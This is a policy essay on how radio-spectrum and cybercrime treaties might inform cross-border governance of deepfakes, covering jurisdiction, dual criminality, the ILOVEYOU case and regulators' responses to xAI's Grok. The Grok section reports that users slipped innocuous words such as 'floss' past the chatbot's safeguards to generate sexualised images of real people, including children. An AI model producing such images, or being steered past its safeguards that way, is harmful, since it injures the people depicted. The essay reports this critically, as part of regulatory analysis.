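# What the cybercrime and radio-spectrum treaties teach about governing synthetic media across borders

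## The radio treaties, the cybercrime treaties and synthetic media

Synthetic media means images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered. A file can reach most countries within minutes, but the police, courts and regulators who might act on it have very little authority outside their own countries. States have written treaties on similar cross-border problems. They began with radio in 1906, because a transmitter in one country can interfere with a station in another. In 2001 they opened the first major cybercrime treaty for signature, because criminals can use computers to steal from people abroad. The radio treaties have been in use for more than a century and the main cybercrime treaty for about twenty-five years, long enough to see where each has worked and where it has not.

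### The radio treaties

In 1902 Prince Heinrich of Prussia, the German Kaiser's brother, tried to send President Theodore Roosevelt a wireless telegram of thanks from the liner *Deutschland*. The Marconi Company staff who ran the coastal station at Nantucket refused it because the ship carried a German rival's equipment, and Marconi's policy was to refuse other firms' traffic except in an emergency. The company argued that its rivals infringed its patents and wanted free use of coastal stations it had paid for. Other governments feared a Marconi monopoly and British dominance of wireless. Germany called a preliminary conference in 1903 and a full one in Berlin in 1906. Thirty countries attended the Berlin conference, according to *International Radiotelegraph Conference (Berlin, 1906)*, from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that now administers the radio treaties.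 The delegates gave priority to the SOS distress signal and required a government licence for every ship station. In an additional agreement, most of them also obliged ships to exchange messages whatever equipment they carried. Great Britain, Italy and four other states stayed out of that agreement, largely because of their ties to Marconi. Resistance ended only at the London conference of 1912, which met shortly after the *Titanic* sank.

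Crowding became the larger problem as broadcasters, aircraft and eventually satellites joined the ships. A 1927 conference in Washington set up a committee to study the technical side of radio, and a 1947 conference in Atlantic City created a board to regulate the use of frequencies, according to the ITU's *Historical Highlights*. The present treaty, the Radio Regulations, allocates frequencies and sets the rules for their use. The latest edition has four volumes and more than 2,000 pages, covers over forty kinds of radio service and sets out the rights and duties of 193 member states (ITU, 2024). States revise the treaty every few years at a world conference. Much of the text is meant to prevent "harmful interference", roughly a signal that endangers a safety service or seriously disrupts a lawful one.

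### The cybercrime treaties

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) explains that the first cybercrime treaty was needed because criminals increasingly act from places other than where their acts take effect, while a national law generally reaches only its own territory. In 1989 the Council of Europe, a human rights and legal organisation separate from the EU, had issued a recommendation on computer crime, which brought national definitions of some offences closer together but bound nobody. By 1996 its crime committee had concluded that a binding instrument was needed. Negotiators started work in April 1997, overran their first deadline by a year, and produced the Budapest Convention, which opened for signature on 23 November 2001 and entered into force on 1 July 2004, according to the Council of Europe's *Milestones*.

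The treaty's parties agree to make a common list of acts criminal, including illegal access to computers, computer-related fraud and offences involving child sexual abuse material. They agree to give their investigators powers to preserve, search and seize electronic evidence, and to help one another quickly. The evidence powers also cover any other crime that someone commits by computer or that leaves electronic evidence, so they can apply to a deepfake case even when no listed offence fits.

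Russia helped prepare the Budapest Convention but was the only member of the Council of Europe that never signed it. In *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’*, an explainer by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, Alexander Seger, formerly executive secretary of the convention's committee, attributes this to Russian officials misreading one article as an infringement of sovereignty. In 2017 Russia took a rival text to the United Nations, aiming to cover as many internet-related crimes as possible. The United States, the EU's members, Japan and others voted against the project in 2019, then joined the drafting and helped shorten the list of offences considerably. The General Assembly adopted the result, the UN Cybercrime Convention, on 24 December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. The two treaties overlap in content but have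 rather different politics behind them.

### How a treaty binds a state

These treaties are written agreements between states. Their duties fall on governments, which carry them out through their own laws, so the treaties don't bind a hacker or a pirate broadcaster directly. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets the rules for how states take on such duties.

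Signature normally comes first, and with most large treaties it does not yet bind the state to the contents. A signatory's one duty, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies. The interval gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. A state can also join later by acceding, which has the same legal effect as ratifying. To accede to the Budapest Convention, a country outside Europe must have a law or draft law that shows it can comply, write to the Council of Europe's Secretary General, and wait for the existing parties to agree on an invitation, according to the Council's *The Convention on Cybercrime (Budapest Convention,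 ETS No. 185) and its Protocols*. Brazil and Ghana joined in this way.

Even a ratified treaty has no force until its conditions for entry into force are met. The UN Cybercrime Convention takes effect on the ninetieth day after the fortieth state deposits its ratification, according to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office. Propp (2026) reported in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* that ninety-six states had signed and three had ratified by early December 2026. Azerbaijan, one of the three, signed in Hanoi. It ratified on 15 April 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, but it cannot yet rely on the Convention to obtain evidence from anyone. Under the Vienna Convention, it is a "contracting State", which has consented to be bound, and it becomes a "party" only once the treaty is in force for it. Algeria has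 signed but not ratified, so it has not consented to be bound. Once a treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith and cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to do so.

States can also join a treaty in part. One way is to make a reservation, a statement on signing or joining that excludes or changes the effect of particular provisions for that state. The treaty may forbid reservations, and in any case a state may not make one that is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. If a reservation frees one state of a duty towards another, the other is also free of that duty towards it. Meduza reported that Russia plans to attach reservations when it ratifies the convention it proposed, though their extent is not yet known. The Berlin delegates of 1906 instead put the contested duty into a separate agreement that six states could decline to join. Modern negotiators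 often do much the same with an optional protocol, an add-on treaty that binds only the states that ratify it.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that is not a party to it, unless that state consents. Vietnam has ratified the UN Cybercrime Convention but the United States has not signed it, so even after it enters into force, the United States will have no duty under it to help a Vietnamese investigator. The Budapest Convention does not create that duty either, because the United States is a party and Vietnam is not. A treaty rule can bind states that never agreed to the treaty only if it becomes customary international law. That requires wide and settled practice among states, and no rule on synthetic media is close to having it.

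### Synthetic media and deepfakes

Deepfakes are a subset of synthetic media. *Discussion Paper on Deepfakes and Criminal Law* (Peralta Gutiérrez, 2026), written for a Council of Europe working group, uses the definition in Article 3(60) of the EU's AI Act: content that AI has generated or manipulated, that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". An AI-made picture of a dragon is synthetic media but not a deepfake. By this definition, the fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved American share prices in 2023 was a deepfake, although it impersonated nobody.

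This definition does not depend on intent, consent or harm. Convincing satire can meet it, and Peralta Gutiérrez accordingly writes that deepfakes are not unlawful in themselves. The definition may also miss some of the worst material. Danish investigators found a producer who sold tens of thousands of AI-generated child sexual abuse images by subscription. On a strict reading, a picture of a child who does not exist is synthetic media but not a deepfake, because it resembles no existing person. The working group still discusses such pictures under the deepfake heading.

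Governments have two different jobs here, which public debate often confuses. One is to punish misuse, and the other is to establish provenance, meaning where a piece of media came from and how someone changed it. A country could do one well and the other badly. Punishing misuse falls to criminal law, where a prosecutor has to show what someone did, to whom and with what intent, and the tool that made the picture may hardly matter. Provenance is mostly handled by engineers, AI companies and platforms, backed by regulators. They use visible labels, watermarks that software can detect, and signed metadata such as Content Credentials, which records a file's origin and edits. The AI Act's disclosure duty is part of this second job. It applies to anyone who uses AI to make deepfakes, whether or not they mean harm, except people acting in a purely personal capacity, and the penalties for ignoring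 it are administrative.

### Three cases

In Almendralejo, a town in Spain, minors took photographs of girls from social media, used an AI application on Telegram to "undress" them, and shared the images in messaging groups. Peralta Gutiérrez reports that the case led to convictions but exposed doubts about whether a synthetic nude fits existing legal definitions of pornography. A label saying "AI-generated" would have done little for the girls, since much of the injury came from the circulation of the pictures, whether or not anyone believed them. The children and the court were all in Spain, and only the tool crossed a border. The EU has since banned "nudification" apps under the AI Act, and the ban began to apply in December 2026, according to the European Commission's "AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying".

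Half of the states that answered a Council of Europe survey in 2025 reported prosecutions or investigations of crimes involving AI, and 77% of the reported offences concerned sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. The survey covers only offences known to the authorities, and a company defrauded with a cloned voice may choose not to report it. The results are therefore a better guide to which offences the authorities already pursue than to which cause the most damage.

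In 2024 the British engineering company Arup disclosed losses of more than 25 million dollars after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video conference with what seemed to be senior executives, who asked for urgent transfers. AI had generated their faces and voices. Fraudsters had earlier cloned a chief executive's voice to obtain hundreds of thousands of dollars from a British firm. Fraud is a crime practically everywhere, but it is difficult to find the callers, the accounts and the evidence, which may be in several countries. Fraudsters have no reason to label their fakes, so a provenance system might have warned the employee only if people had learned to distrust calls without credentials.

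The political case dates from March 2022, in the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when a fabricated video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky calling on Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. The video failed quickly, either because the fake was poor or because the public was alert, so it mainly illustrates what such a video might do. This is the hardest of the three cases to bring under a treaty. Investigators cannot count on help from the police of a country theirs is at war with. If a government made the video, its own courts may never try anyone for it. States that agree about fraud also disagree about which political falsehoods, if any, should be crimes.

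The radio and cybercrime treaties grew out of conditions that may not hold for synthetic media. A government whose radio stations drown out its neighbour's can expect the same in return, and in 1906 officials could find and license a ship's transmitter. The Budapest drafters could build on offences that their states had already begun to define in similar terms. A deepfake does little harm to the country it comes from, and anyone with a phone can make one, but many of the things people do with deepfakes were crimes long before AI. Which conditions made the earlier treaties work or fail, and how many of them apply to synthetic media?

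## Jurisdiction: when the act and the harm are in different countries

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people and events, which lawyers divide into the powers to make laws, try cases and enforce the law. Many parliaments make laws that cover acts abroad. A court can try someone for such an act, usually once the defendant is in the country, though some legal systems allow a trial in the defendant's absence. The power to enforce, by arresting a suspect, searching a house or seizing a server, nearly always stops at the border unless the other state consents. When Israeli agents abducted Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, from Argentina in 1960, the UN Security Council asked Israel to make reparation, though the same resolution expressed concern that Eichmann should face justice.

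The usual authority for distinguishing between applying a law to events abroad and enforcing it there is the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish collier on the high seas, killing eight Turks. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch when the ship reached Constantinople, and France objected. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, found for Turkey on its president's casting vote. The judges held that a state may not exercise its power on foreign territory without permission, but that it has wide freedom to apply its own laws and courts to events abroad. States later reversed the result for ship collisions by treaty, and they now generally expect a real link between a state and the act it punishes.

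The UN Cybercrime Convention keeps the limit on enforcement. Article 5 gives no party the right to perform, in another state's territory, functions that the other state's law reserves for its own authorities. This clause is common in UN crime treaties, and many governments attach great symbolic weight to it, according to *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025).

### One image, four countries

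Suppose a man in state X makes a sexual deepfake of a woman who lives in state Z. He uses an app that a company runs from state Y on servers in state W, and he posts the image where her colleagues see it. Several states can claim jurisdiction on different grounds.

Territory is the most widely accepted ground for jurisdiction. State X can claim the case because the man gave the instruction there, and state Y because the company does business there. State W has a weaker claim because only the machines are there, but its police may be the only ones who can lawfully seize them.

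State Z can argue that part of the offence took place on its territory, because people saw the image there, or it can rely on effects, meaning that the harm was felt there. In 2002 Australia's High Court let the businessman Joseph Gutnick sue the American publisher Dow Jones for defamation in his home state of Victoria, over an article stored on servers in New Jersey, because readers in Victoria had downloaded it. That was a civil case, but a prosecutor in state Z would reason similarly. People can see an online picture almost anywhere, so if any effect were enough, almost any government could apply its own rules to it. States that use this ground therefore usually look for substantial harm or some sign that the offender aimed at the country.

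Nationality can give jurisdiction to states where neither the act nor the harm took place. If the man is a citizen of a fifth country, that country may punish what he does abroad. If the woman is a citizen of a sixth, that country may claim jurisdiction because she is the victim. Governments have accepted this ground more reluctantly because it exposes people to the laws of countries they may never have thought about. On the high seas, the state where a ship is registered can apply its law to the man, but only if he made the image on board.

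Most of these claims could be lawful at once, but the states differ in their power to enforce them. State X can arrest the man, state Y can close the company, and state W can seize the servers. State Z, where the woman lives, can do little unless the man travels there, the company has assets or business there, or the other states help.

### What the cybercrime treaties settle

Article 22 of the Budapest Convention requires each party to claim jurisdiction over the treaty's offences committed on its territory, on ships flying its flag or on aircraft registered there. Each party must also be able to try its own nationals for offences abroad, if the act is a crime where they committed it or took place outside every state's territory. A party may opt out of any of these grounds except territory. Under the convention's Explanatory Report, a state can claim territorial jurisdiction when the computer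 under attack is on its soil, even if the attacker is not. This works well for hacking, but in the deepfake example nobody has attacked a computer in state Z, so its courts would have to treat the spread of the image there as part of the offence.

The UN Cybercrime Convention, also in its Article 22, requires parties to establish jurisdiction only over offences committed on their territory, ships or aircraft. It allows them to add offences by their nationals, offences against their nationals, and offences against the state itself. Digital Watch's *Comparative analysis* of the two treaties includes the criticism that jurisdiction over offences against nationals would let states interfere in one another's domestic affairs. That seems overstated as a point about jurisdiction alone. The Budapest Convention also leaves parties free to use wider grounds from their own law. The UN text makes the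 optional grounds subject to Article 5, so a state that claims jurisdiction because the victim was its citizen still can't send police abroad. The criticism is stronger where a government uses such a claim to ask another for a suspect or for data.

Neither the Budapest Convention nor the UN cybercrime convention ranks competing claims to jurisdiction. Under the Budapest Convention, parties that claim the same case must consult "where appropriate" about which should prosecute, and the Explanatory Report allows a party to delay or decline if consulting might harm its investigation. The UN convention also calls for consultation. No tribunal settles these disputes, and neither treaty has a general rule against a second trial in another country. In practice, the state that holds the suspect is in the strongest position to prosecute.

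Both treaties partly address the opposite problem, in which nobody prosecutes. Many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens. A state that refuses for this reason alone must, if the other state asks, put the case before its own prosecutors. State X could therefore refuse to extradite the man but would have to submit his case to its prosecutors if state Z asked, provided both states are parties and the image falls under an offence the treaty covers.

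European governments have shown only moderate interest in going further. According to Peralta Gutiérrez, ten of the sixteen states that answered a Council of Europe questionnaire on deepfakes in January 2026 wanted a new instrument to cover criminal liability, but only seven wanted it to cover jurisdiction.

### ILOVEYOU and dual criminality

On 4 May 2000, e-mails with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" began to spread. Each carried an attached program disguised as a love letter. When someone opened it, the program overwrote files and mailed itself to everyone in the victim's address book. Mail systems in many countries stopped working. Sosa, in a paper for a UN-affiliated crime-prevention institute in Japan, puts the damage at about $5.5 billion and notes that some reports say $10 billion. Such totals are rough, but no one disputed that the harm was enormous and that almost all of it occurred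 outside the Philippines, where the program came from.

Investigators took about a week to trace the program to Onel de Guzman, a programming student in Manila. Sosa dates his arrest to 11 May. De Guzman apologised and said he had not meant to cause such harm, but at the time he admitted only that he might have released the program by accident. Two decades later he told the journalist Geoff White that he had written it to steal passwords for internet access he could not afford.

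Finding a crime to charge him with was harder. The Philippines had no law on computer crime, so investigators settled on a 1998 statute about the fraudulent use of "access devices" such as credit cards and passwords, which carried up to twenty years in prison. Within weeks a senior justice official ruled that the statute did not apply to computer crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in 'Love Bug' Case, Official Rules*. Investigators pressed on, but in August the Department of Justice dismissed all the charges. It said they either did not apply to hacking or lacked sufficient evidence, CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook* reported. Insufficient evidence was part of the problem, but the gap in the law was the larger part. In September the investigators asked for the charges to be revived, without success.

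Cutler (2000) reported for Voice of America, in *Philippines / Cyber Law*, that an electronic commerce bill had been before the Philippine Congress for four years. The president signed it in June 2000, six weeks after the outbreak, but its new hacking offence could not apply to what de Guzman had done in May. Most legal systems have the same rule, often cited as *nullum crimen sine lege*, that an act is a crime only if a law in force at the time made it one.

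The United States could have tried him, since it had a computer crime statute and had suffered much of the damage. Three years later, the FBI was still seeking his extradition, a Philippine police official said in *FBI still out to get virus man* (2003). But the extradition treaty between the two countries covers only conduct that both punish with more than a year in prison, a condition called dual criminality. Since Philippine law had not made the act a crime, the Philippines had no duty to extradite him and never did.

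Dual criminality is meant to spare people from being extradited for something their own country allows. The rule that protected de Guzman would also protect a satirist whose deepfake insulted a foreign ruler, so a government that values free speech would be foolish to give it up. The test usually compares the conduct rather than the name of the offence, so it can be met when one state punishes a sexual deepfake as harassment and another as image abuse. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo explain that obliging states to criminalise the same acts helps them meet the dual criminality condition. The Philippines passed a broad cybercrime law in 2012 and joined the Budapest Convention in 2018, so someone who did what de Guzman did would now face trial at home and possible extradition.

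Similar gaps still arise for synthetic media. In Britain it was already a crime to share an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, but Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, noted that creating or requesting one would become a crime only on 6 February 2026. The surge in such images from the chatbot Grok had peaked about a month earlier. Like de Guzman, a person in Britain who made such an image in early January and kept it private acted before the relevant offence was in force.

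### The licensing state in radio

Governments have agreed in advance which of them must act against radio interference. Under Article 18 of the Radio Regulations, no private person or company may operate a transmitter without a licence from the government responsible for it. A ship's station gets its licence from the state whose flag the ship flies, wherever the ship sails. If a signal disrupts a service in another country, the government there takes the matter up with the licensing government, which must investigate and make the operator comply. The complaining government doesn't need to prove criminal intent, seek extradition or show that both countries criminalise the same conduct.

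A cybercrime treaty, by contrast, obliges state X to have a suitable offence and to cooperate, but does not make state X answerable for what the man did to the woman in state Z. No government has licensed the app as it licenses transmitters, and state Y may not know that the app exists until someone complains. Governments could license the companies that sell image generators, which are far fewer than their users, but a user who runs a downloaded model at home would not need such a company.

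### Regulating through the market

A government that can't enforce its law in another country can still set conditions for doing business with its own residents. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act, for example, applies the law to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is established. It also covers providers and professional users outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. The Act's introductory recitals narrow this second rule to output intended for use in the EU.

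If state Z is an EU member, a company in state Y that offers its app to customers there clearly falls under the Act. If the company has no European customers and a man elsewhere sends an image to the woman's colleagues, it is doubtful whether the Act covers the company, because the man intended the image for Europe but the company may not have. The man could rely on the Act's exception for personal use.

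A large company that breaks the Act's outright bans can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fine matters to a firm with European customers, staff or bank accounts, but a firm with none of these can ignore it, and the regulator can then only block the service.

### What regulators achieved over Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is also available on the social media platform X, formerly Twitter (unrelated to state X in the example). On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI introduced a button that let users edit pictures on the platform, including other people's. Users soon found that harmless-looking words such as "floss" got past the safeguards and produced sexualised images of real people, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images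 between 29 December and 8 January, more than 23,000 of them of children. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada cites these figures in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) but takes no position on the exact number.

Canada had to explain why its privacy law applied to two American companies. Its courts ask whether there is a "real and substantial connection" to the country. The commissioner pointed to the platform's 8.8 million daily users in Canada and Grok's 1.3 million, to subscription revenue, and to the flow of personal data across the border. The companies did not need offices there. They argued that users were responsible for the images they requested, which would have made each image the act of a private person somewhere in the world. The commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool,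 hosted it and offered it commercially. This reasoning helps with jurisdiction because it ties the act to a business that can be found.

Indonesia and Malaysia acted first. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that both had blocked Grok by 12 January, and the Philippines followed on 16 January. A block needs no help from the provider's home state, because domestic internet companies carry it out, but it also cuts off everyone who uses the service lawfully. All three governments soon lifted their blocks. *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (AFP, 2026) reports that Malaysia did so after confirming new safeguards, and that Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February, after the platform promised to obey its laws. The Philippines obtained undertakings from a foreign company within weeks, although it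 had been unable to charge its own citizen in 2000.

The companies did change the product. On 8 January xAI stopped Grok's public account on the platform from answering requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, and on 14 January it extended the measure to its other versions. The research group AI Forensics had found people in minimal clothing in over half of some 20,000 Grok images from the turn of the year. By 13 and 14 January the share in its sample was close to 10%. Regulators can't take all the credit for this large fall, because the first change came amid a public outcry and before any country had blocked Grok, though three days after Ofcom contacted the platform.

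The platform also promised on 14 January to "geoblock" the creation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing in countries where such images are illegal, according to NTD's *Philippines to End Ban on X's AI Chatbot Grok*. A geoblock depends on where the user is. If state Z bans such images and state X does not, it stops users in state Z but still lets the man in state X make a picture of the woman in state Z. Market rules protect her only if the provider applies them everywhere or his country has the same rules.

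Formal penalties have been much slower. Canada's commissioner concluded in June that the companies had broken the law and recommended suspending the image tool until they could show the safeguards worked. The companies declined, but agreed to outside audits and quarterly reports. The commissioner has no power to issue orders or fines, according to its news release, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). The platform told the commissioner that its measures had roughly halved violations by Grok, but did not say how many there had been. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

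Ofcom has stronger powers. It can fine a company up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, and it can ask a court to make British payment firms, advertisers and internet providers cut off a service. British courts can enforce orders against these firms even when the company itself is out of reach. But Ofcom said in February that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act mostly covers what users share with one another or find by searching. Its investigation of X was still open on 14 October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). By then X had fixed a fault that Ofcom found during the investigation, but it was in the age checks for pornography and had little to do with Grok.

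The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the platform had filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok, and had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The Commission had already fined the company 120 million euros in December 2025 for other breaches of the same law. By 3 December 2026, more than ten months into the Grok investigation, the Commission had not announced a decision, and the US administration was pressing European regulators to scale back their enforcement.

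## Harmful interference: how the radio treaties define harm and why states mostly comply

Canada, Britain and the EU each examined Grok under a different law, and each law describes the harm differently. Radio regulators have shared one definition of harmful interference since 1947, and governments hostile to one another still use it.

### The definition

Interference is the effect of unwanted radio energy on reception, such as degraded service, misread messages or lost information, and only some of it counts as harmful. The Radio Regulations (ITU, *Radioreglement 1979*, English text published by the Dutch government, 2023) set a low threshold for safety services, which people use to protect life and property. Interference with a safety service is harmful as soon as it "endangers the functioning" of the service, so interference with an aircraft's landing signal can be harmful before the signal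 is lost.

For services other than safety services, interference is harmful only if it seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts them. A faint crackle does not qualify, and a single short break usually doesn't either. The service must also comply with the Radio Regulations, so a pirate broadcaster has no claim when a licensed station drowns it out.

The definition of harmful interference does not depend on motive or message. A faulty transmitter can cause the same harmful interference as a deliberate jammer, whether the lost programme is a hymn or a political broadcast.

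The definition contains no number either, although engineers can measure the signals. They use a "protection ratio", the lowest ratio of wanted to unwanted signal that still gives acceptable reception. It is expressed in decibels as 10 × log₁₀(wanted power ÷ unwanted power), so at 30 decibels the wanted signal must be a thousand times as strong. Interference within the agreed figures is "permissible", and two states may accept more between themselves if no other state suffers. Whether interference beyond that point is harmful remains a judgement. In 2014, advisers to the FCC, the American communications regulator, called that judgement "technically complex and highly subjective" (cited in Tenhula and Frank, 2025, *The Untold History of "Harmful Interference"*).

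### From Berlin to Atlantic City

For more than forty years the treaties required states to avoid interference but did not define it. At the Berlin conference of 1903, the German delegate pointed out that radio waves spread in all directions and that neighbouring stations could not yet operate at the same time without disturbance. He wanted governments to take every precaution against "reciprocal interference". The 1906 treaty required states to organise their stations, as far as possible, to avoid disturbing others. Its regulations set wavelengths of 300 and 600 metres for particular stations and required all stations to use no more energy than they needed.

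Rear Admiral Henry Manney, an American delegate at Berlin, told the US Senate in 1908 that wireless was "simply chaos", because a powerful station overcame a weaker neighbour unless their wavelengths differed widely. The president of a small wireless company opposed the treaty, writing to the senators that inventors would soon solve the problem and that ratification would leave them no reason to try. The United States did not ratify until 1912.

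Delegates in Washington in 1927 agreed on the first table that reserved frequency bands for particular services, though only as a guide. They also gave priority to the first country to request a frequency. In Madrid in 1932, states committed to following the table for any station that could cause serious international interference. The regulations of 1938 used the word "interference" more than 75 times, sometimes qualified as "serious" or "detrimental", but did not define it.

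By 1947 the war had left the international list of frequencies useless, since it included many stations that no longer existed and omitted many new ones. The board created at Atlantic City had to examine whether a proposed station would cause harmful interference to one already on the register, so delegates needed to agree on what the phrase meant. The United States, Britain, Canada, the Soviet Union and France had all sent in draft definitions, and the drafting group found them almost identical in meaning. France explained that safety services cannot tolerate delay, so any hindrance to them amounts to jamming, while other services should have to show repeated trouble. It hoped a definition would give governments a legal basis for complaints and discourage excessive ones.

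The main disagreement was about household appliances, because France wanted to count interference from electrical equipment as well as from radio stations. The American delegate warned that manufacturers would have to make costly changes to domestic devices and car spark plugs. Tenhula and Frank found that five delegates settled the text in about an hour on the evening of 25 July 1947, and that only the American opposed the word "induction", which extended the definition to appliances. A 1959 conference added serious degradation to the list of harms, and a 1979 conference defined "interference" separately.

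The ITU's constitution now sets a stricter rule for radio stations than for electrical apparatus. Stations "must" operate without causing harmful interference to lawful services abroad, while for electrical apparatus states only recognise the need to take "all practicable steps" to prevent it.

### How a station gets a protected frequency

Suppose a European government wants to let a phone company build a mast near its border, using the band from 3,600 to 3,800 megahertz.

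The work begins years earlier at a world conference, where states allocate each band to one or more services. The resulting table divides the world into three regions, and in the region that includes Europe, mobile networks have "primary" status in this band. If they had "secondary" status, the company would have to avoid interfering with primary stations and could not complain of interference from them, even if other countries built those stations later.

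The government then licenses the mast to use a particular frequency under set conditions, which the treaty calls an assignment. If the mast could cause harmful interference abroad, the assignment must follow the table. A government may depart from the table only on condition that the station causes no harmful interference to lawful stations and claims no protection from their interference.

Before the mast goes into service, the government has to calculate how strong the signal will be across the border. Without the neighbour's agreement, a signal in this band may not exceed −154.5 decibels relative to one watt per square metre in each 4 kilohertz, three metres above the ground, for more than 20% of the time. That is about a third of a millionth of a billionth of a watt per square metre. A satellite can affect many countries, so its government must coordinate with more of them or, for some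 systems, publish the plans and give other countries four months to comment.

The government next notifies the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau, which checks the assignment against the table and the other rules. If the assignment passes, the Bureau records it in the Master International Frequency Register with a "right to international recognition". Other governments must then take the mast into account when they assign frequencies. If a station that breaks the rules causes harmful interference to the mast, that station must end the interference as soon as it is notified. A station gains no priority by transmitting before its government has completed the procedure.

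Registration therefore gives a government something valuable in return for following the rules. But states keep "entire freedom" over their military radio installations, which must observe the measures against harmful interference only "so far as possible".

### Why most states comply

A simple game shows why a government would follow the plan even if nobody could punish it. Two neighbouring countries, A and B, each run one station of equal power, and two channels are available. The payoffs are illustrative, with A's listed first.

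| | B uses channel 1 | B uses channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses channel 1** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **A uses channel 2** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

The two stations have audiences only if they use separate channels. Using separate channels is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither country can gain by changing its own channel alone. But there are two such outcomes, and the countries need a way to choose between them. The treaty's table and register give them one through their rules on priority.

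Real stations are not always equally strong. One that can drown out its neighbour, as in Manney's complaint, has less reason to move, though the neighbour may respond by building a bigger transmitter. There may also be more stations than channels. In 1926 a federal court and then the acting attorney general found that the US Commerce Secretary had no authority to control the hours, power or frequencies of private stations. Between July 1926 and March 1927, more than 200 new stations began broadcasting on whatever wavelength they chose, causing a great deal of interference. Most owners would have been better off with an orderly plan, but nobody had the authority to impose one until Congress restored licensing in 1927. The radio treaties depend on such domestic control, because a government can keep its promise to a neighbour only if its own broadcasters obey its rules.

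### When a state gains from the harm, or does not feel it

The incentive disappears if B wants A's broadcasts silenced. B now gains when the two signals collide:

| | B jams channel 1 | B jams channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A broadcasts on channel 1** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **A broadcasts on channel 2** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |

No outcome here is stable, because B wants to follow wherever A moves, and a public register helps B find its target. ITU's *Radio Interference* explains that the treaty forbids jamming through its ban on unnecessary, false or misleading transmissions. But B has no reason of its own to obey, and governments have jammed foreign broadcasts anyway. B may hold back if A can retaliate. If A's jamming would make B lose a service worth 3, B would lose more than the 2 it gains by jamming A.

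Synthetic media usually presents a different problem, in which a government is not hostile to the victims but has little reason to help them. Suppose residents of countries A and B make fraudulent deepfakes aimed at the other country. Policing its own residents costs each government 1 unit and saves the other country 3.

| | B polices | B ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **A polices** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A ignores** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

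Whatever B does, A is better off ignoring the problem, and vice versa. Both therefore end up with nothing, although both would prefer that both police. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty can help if the countries face the same choice every year. Suppose each polices until the other stops, and then stops for good. Cheating yields 3 once, while cooperation yields 2 every year, so cooperation is the better choice as long as a government values next year's payoff at more than a third of this year's. That condition is easy to meet, but the argument assumes that each government can see whether the other is policing. A country can hear a neighbour's jamming, but a fake video may not show where it was made or whether the police there tried to find its maker.

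Cooperation is harder if the fakes travel only from A to B. B has no exporters to police on A's behalf, so A loses 1 by policing its own and gets nothing back. B must then offer money or help with some other problem, or make a threat, such as closing its market. The EU relies on its market in this way when it fines foreign companies that serve Europeans.

A government may still act for domestic reasons. The children in the Almendralejo case all lived in Spain, so the Spanish authorities did not need another country's promise before prosecuting. If policing saves a government's own residents more than it costs, the government will do it anyway, and some foreign victims will benefit. The dilemma is most serious for fraudsters who target only foreigners and for governments that make political fakes themselves, much like governments that jam radio signals.

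### Does synthetic media resemble interference?

The radio system works partly because interference can be measured, does not depend on what is being transmitted, is mostly mutual and is tied to a scarce resource. Synthetic media causes several kinds of harm, and they differ on each of these points.

Radio interference is easier to measure than the harms of synthetic media. Engineers can predict the strength of a mast's signal at the border before anyone builds the mast, and the neighbouring state can check the result with a receiver. No instrument can measure the harm of a sexual deepfake, which depends on who is in it, whether she consented and who saw it. Arup could count the money it lost to the fake video conference, but only afterwards. Unlabelled media is easier to detect, because software can check whether a file carries a valid watermark or signed metadata. But a missing label is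 weak evidence that a file is synthetic, since most genuine photographs lack one too. Loss of trust in genuine recordings is harder still to measure. Pollsters can ask people whether they believe what they see, but they could hardly attribute a change in the answers to one video or one country.

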